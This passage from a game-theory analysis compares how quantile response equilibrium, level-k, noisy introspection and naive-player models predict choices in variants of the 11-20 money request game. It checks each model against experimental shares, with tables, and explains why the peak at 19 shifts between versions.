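For example, when λ is 0.6, 15% of players choose 19, 14% choose 18 and 13% choose 17. These percentages are almost the same as in the QRE without naive players. The next table gives the limits for the three shares of naive players that Compte uses with the second variant, in this version of the game or a finer one.

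| Share of naive players | Share choosing 19 | Combined share of 17 to 19 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | 30% |
| 13% | Less than 13% | Less than 39% |
| 15% | Less than 15% | Less than 45% |

If 10% of players are naive, the strategic players choose each of the nine other numbers equally often, whatever their precision. Each of those numbers then earns the bonus 10% of the time, so strategic players have no reason to prefer one to another.

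A second reported result also differs from what the payoffs imply. Strategic players can average more than 20 shekels only if more than 15% of players are naive, but Compte puts this threshold at 11% and says players have a reason to remain strategic only above it. If 11% are naive, choosing 19 pays 17 + 0.11 × 20 = 19.2 shekels, and the lower numbers pay less.

These limits apply to the model without trembles, which are errors that make players choose a number near the one they aim at. Compte includes trembles in the calculations for the basic version but doesn't mention them in the description of the costless-iterations version or in the legend of its figure. In both the text and the experiment, choosing 20 pays 20 shekels and choosing any lower number pays 17 or 37. The reported 64% is therefore still inconsistent with the model as published, and it is not good evidence that naive players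 solve the problem.

With naive players in the model, a researcher can set the share for 20 directly, and when they make up more than 10% of the population, 19 becomes the most common choice among strategic players. But to match the 40% of students who chose 19, more than 40% of players would have to be naive and choose 20, and only 15% of students chose 20.

Compte also considered a finer version with numbers from 110 to 200, in which a player wins a bonus by choosing 1 to 10 less than the other player. The bonus shrinks slightly as the gap grows. With 10% naive players, the second variant predicts 67% of choices between 170 and 199, with a large peak at 190 and a smaller one at 183. About 30% fall between 170 and 185. Compte notes that these choices would require at least 15 levels if each level undercut the previous one by a single unit. The limits in the table don't apply to this version,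 because one number can win the bonus against ten others. Nobody has reported an experiment with it, so these predictions are untested.

### Level-k and noisy introspection

As in the cycle version, level-k can produce a peak at 19 because level 1 players don't expect many others to choose 19 too. The students' explanations are consistent with this. Arad and Rubinstein report that those who chose 17, 18 or 19 generally described a series of steps, while those who chose lower numbers were guessing.

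A level-k model with levels 0 to 3 and a group that chooses at random can match the shares of the top four numbers exactly. It puts about 25% of students in the random group, 13% at level 0, 37% at level 1, 18% at level 2 and 7% at level 3. But as in the basic version, a close fit with four adjustable parameters is weak evidence for the model.

The next table gives a harder test of several models. It shows their predictions for the costless-iterations version, using parameters that Goeree and colleagues estimated from a different experiment, the basic version in Zurich. Both level-k models assume that errors are equally likely to land on any number. The score is on the same scale as for the rearranged games.

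| Number | Students | QRE | Noisy introspection | Level-k from random choice | Level-k from 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 15% | 13% | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| 19 | 40% | 12% | 12% | 22% | 22% |
| 18 | 21% | 11% | 11% | 14% | 21% |
| 17 | 9% | 10% | 10% | 8% | 14% |
| 16 | 4% | 9% | 9% | 6% | 8% |
| 11 to 15 | 11% | 45% | 44% | 24% | 20% |
| Score | | 17% | 20% | 67% | 74% |

This is nearly the reverse of the ranking in the rearranged games, where QRE and noisy introspection scored about 80% and level-k from 20 with the same kind of errors scored 17%. Of the four models, only level-k from 20 predicts 19 as the most common choice, although it predicts a share of 22% rather than 40%.

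Noisy introspection does so poorly because its players expect so much noise. If the opponent chooses at random, 20 pays 20 shekels and every other number pays 19 on average. With the noise level from Zurich, a level 1 player responds to this small difference by choosing 20 only 16% of the time. Choosing 19 is better than choosing 20 only if the opponent chooses 20 more than 15% of the time, so a level 2 player gains only 0.2 shekels on average by choosing 19. Level 2 players choose 19 more than any other number, but only 17% of the time, and this peak disappears when the other levels are added.

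Noisy introspection would fit better with less noise. If the noise level were 0.5 instead of 1.862 and the average level were 1.5, 45% of level 1 players would choose 20 and nearly all level 2 players would choose 19. Overall, 29% of players would choose 19, 17% would choose 20 and 17% would choose 18. Noisy introspection can therefore produce the peak at 19 if researchers let the noise level differ between versions, while QRE can't produce it at any noise level.

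### Mistaken beliefs about naive players

Levin and Zhang (2022), in *Bridging Level-K to Nash Equilibrium*, proposed a model in which some players are naive and choose at random. The rest correctly predict how other strategic players behave but may be wrong about how many players are naive, and they choose best responses given these beliefs. They behave like level 1 players if they believe everyone else is naive, and play the Nash equilibrium if they believe nobody is.

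Levin and Zhang tested this model on the basic version of the 11-20 game. It fits best if 34% of players are naive but strategic players believe 73% are. It then predicts that 16% will choose 19, 28% will choose 18 and 32% will choose 17, close to the 12%, 30% and 32% observed in Tel Aviv. Its mean squared error is 5.6, compared with 35.9 for the best mixture of levels 1 to 3. However, that mixture was at a disadvantage because it had no random players to account for the low requests.

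The same two parameter values do not fit the costless-iterations version. They give predicted shares of 22% each for 20, 19 and 18, and 12% for 17. Changing the values can't create a peak at 19, because naive players choose all numbers equally often and strategic players never choose 19 more often than 20. If they did, they would expect 18 to win more often than 19, so none of them would choose 19. Misjudging the number of naive players therefore can't explain the peak by itself if strategic players predict each other correctly.

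### Why the peak moved up from the basic version

If level-k reasoning starts from 20, a player at a given level should choose the same number in all three versions of the game. It therefore doesn't explain why 19 was so much more popular in the cycle and costless-iterations versions than in the basic one.

The change may have occurred because level 1 players best respond to random choices. In the basic version, that best response is 19. In the costless-iterations version it is 20, because every other number pays 19 shekels on average. It is also 20 in the cycle version, because the chance of winning against 11 raises the average payoff from requesting 20 to 22 shekels, while requesting 19 pays 21. In both of these variants, level 1 players would therefore move from 19 to 20, level 2 players from 18 to 19, and level 3 players from 17 to 18.

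To test this, suppose that a third of students choose at random and the others have the levels implied by their choices in the basic version.

| Number | Predicted for both versions | Costless-iterations version | Cycle version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 12% | 15% | 13% |
| 19 | 30% | 40% | 47% |
| 18 | 32% | 21% | 22% |
| 17 | 6% | 9% | 10% |

The prediction has too many players choosing 18 and too few choosing 19, but it captures most of the shift and explains why the two versions gave such similar results. It does not assume that students reason less deeply when 20 is more prominent.

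The students' explanations in the basic version fit this account less well, because the students started their reasoning from 20 rather than from a player who chooses at random. In the other two versions, the starting point is harder to infer from the explanations, because a level 2 player who starts from random choice also expects others to take 20 and so chooses 19.
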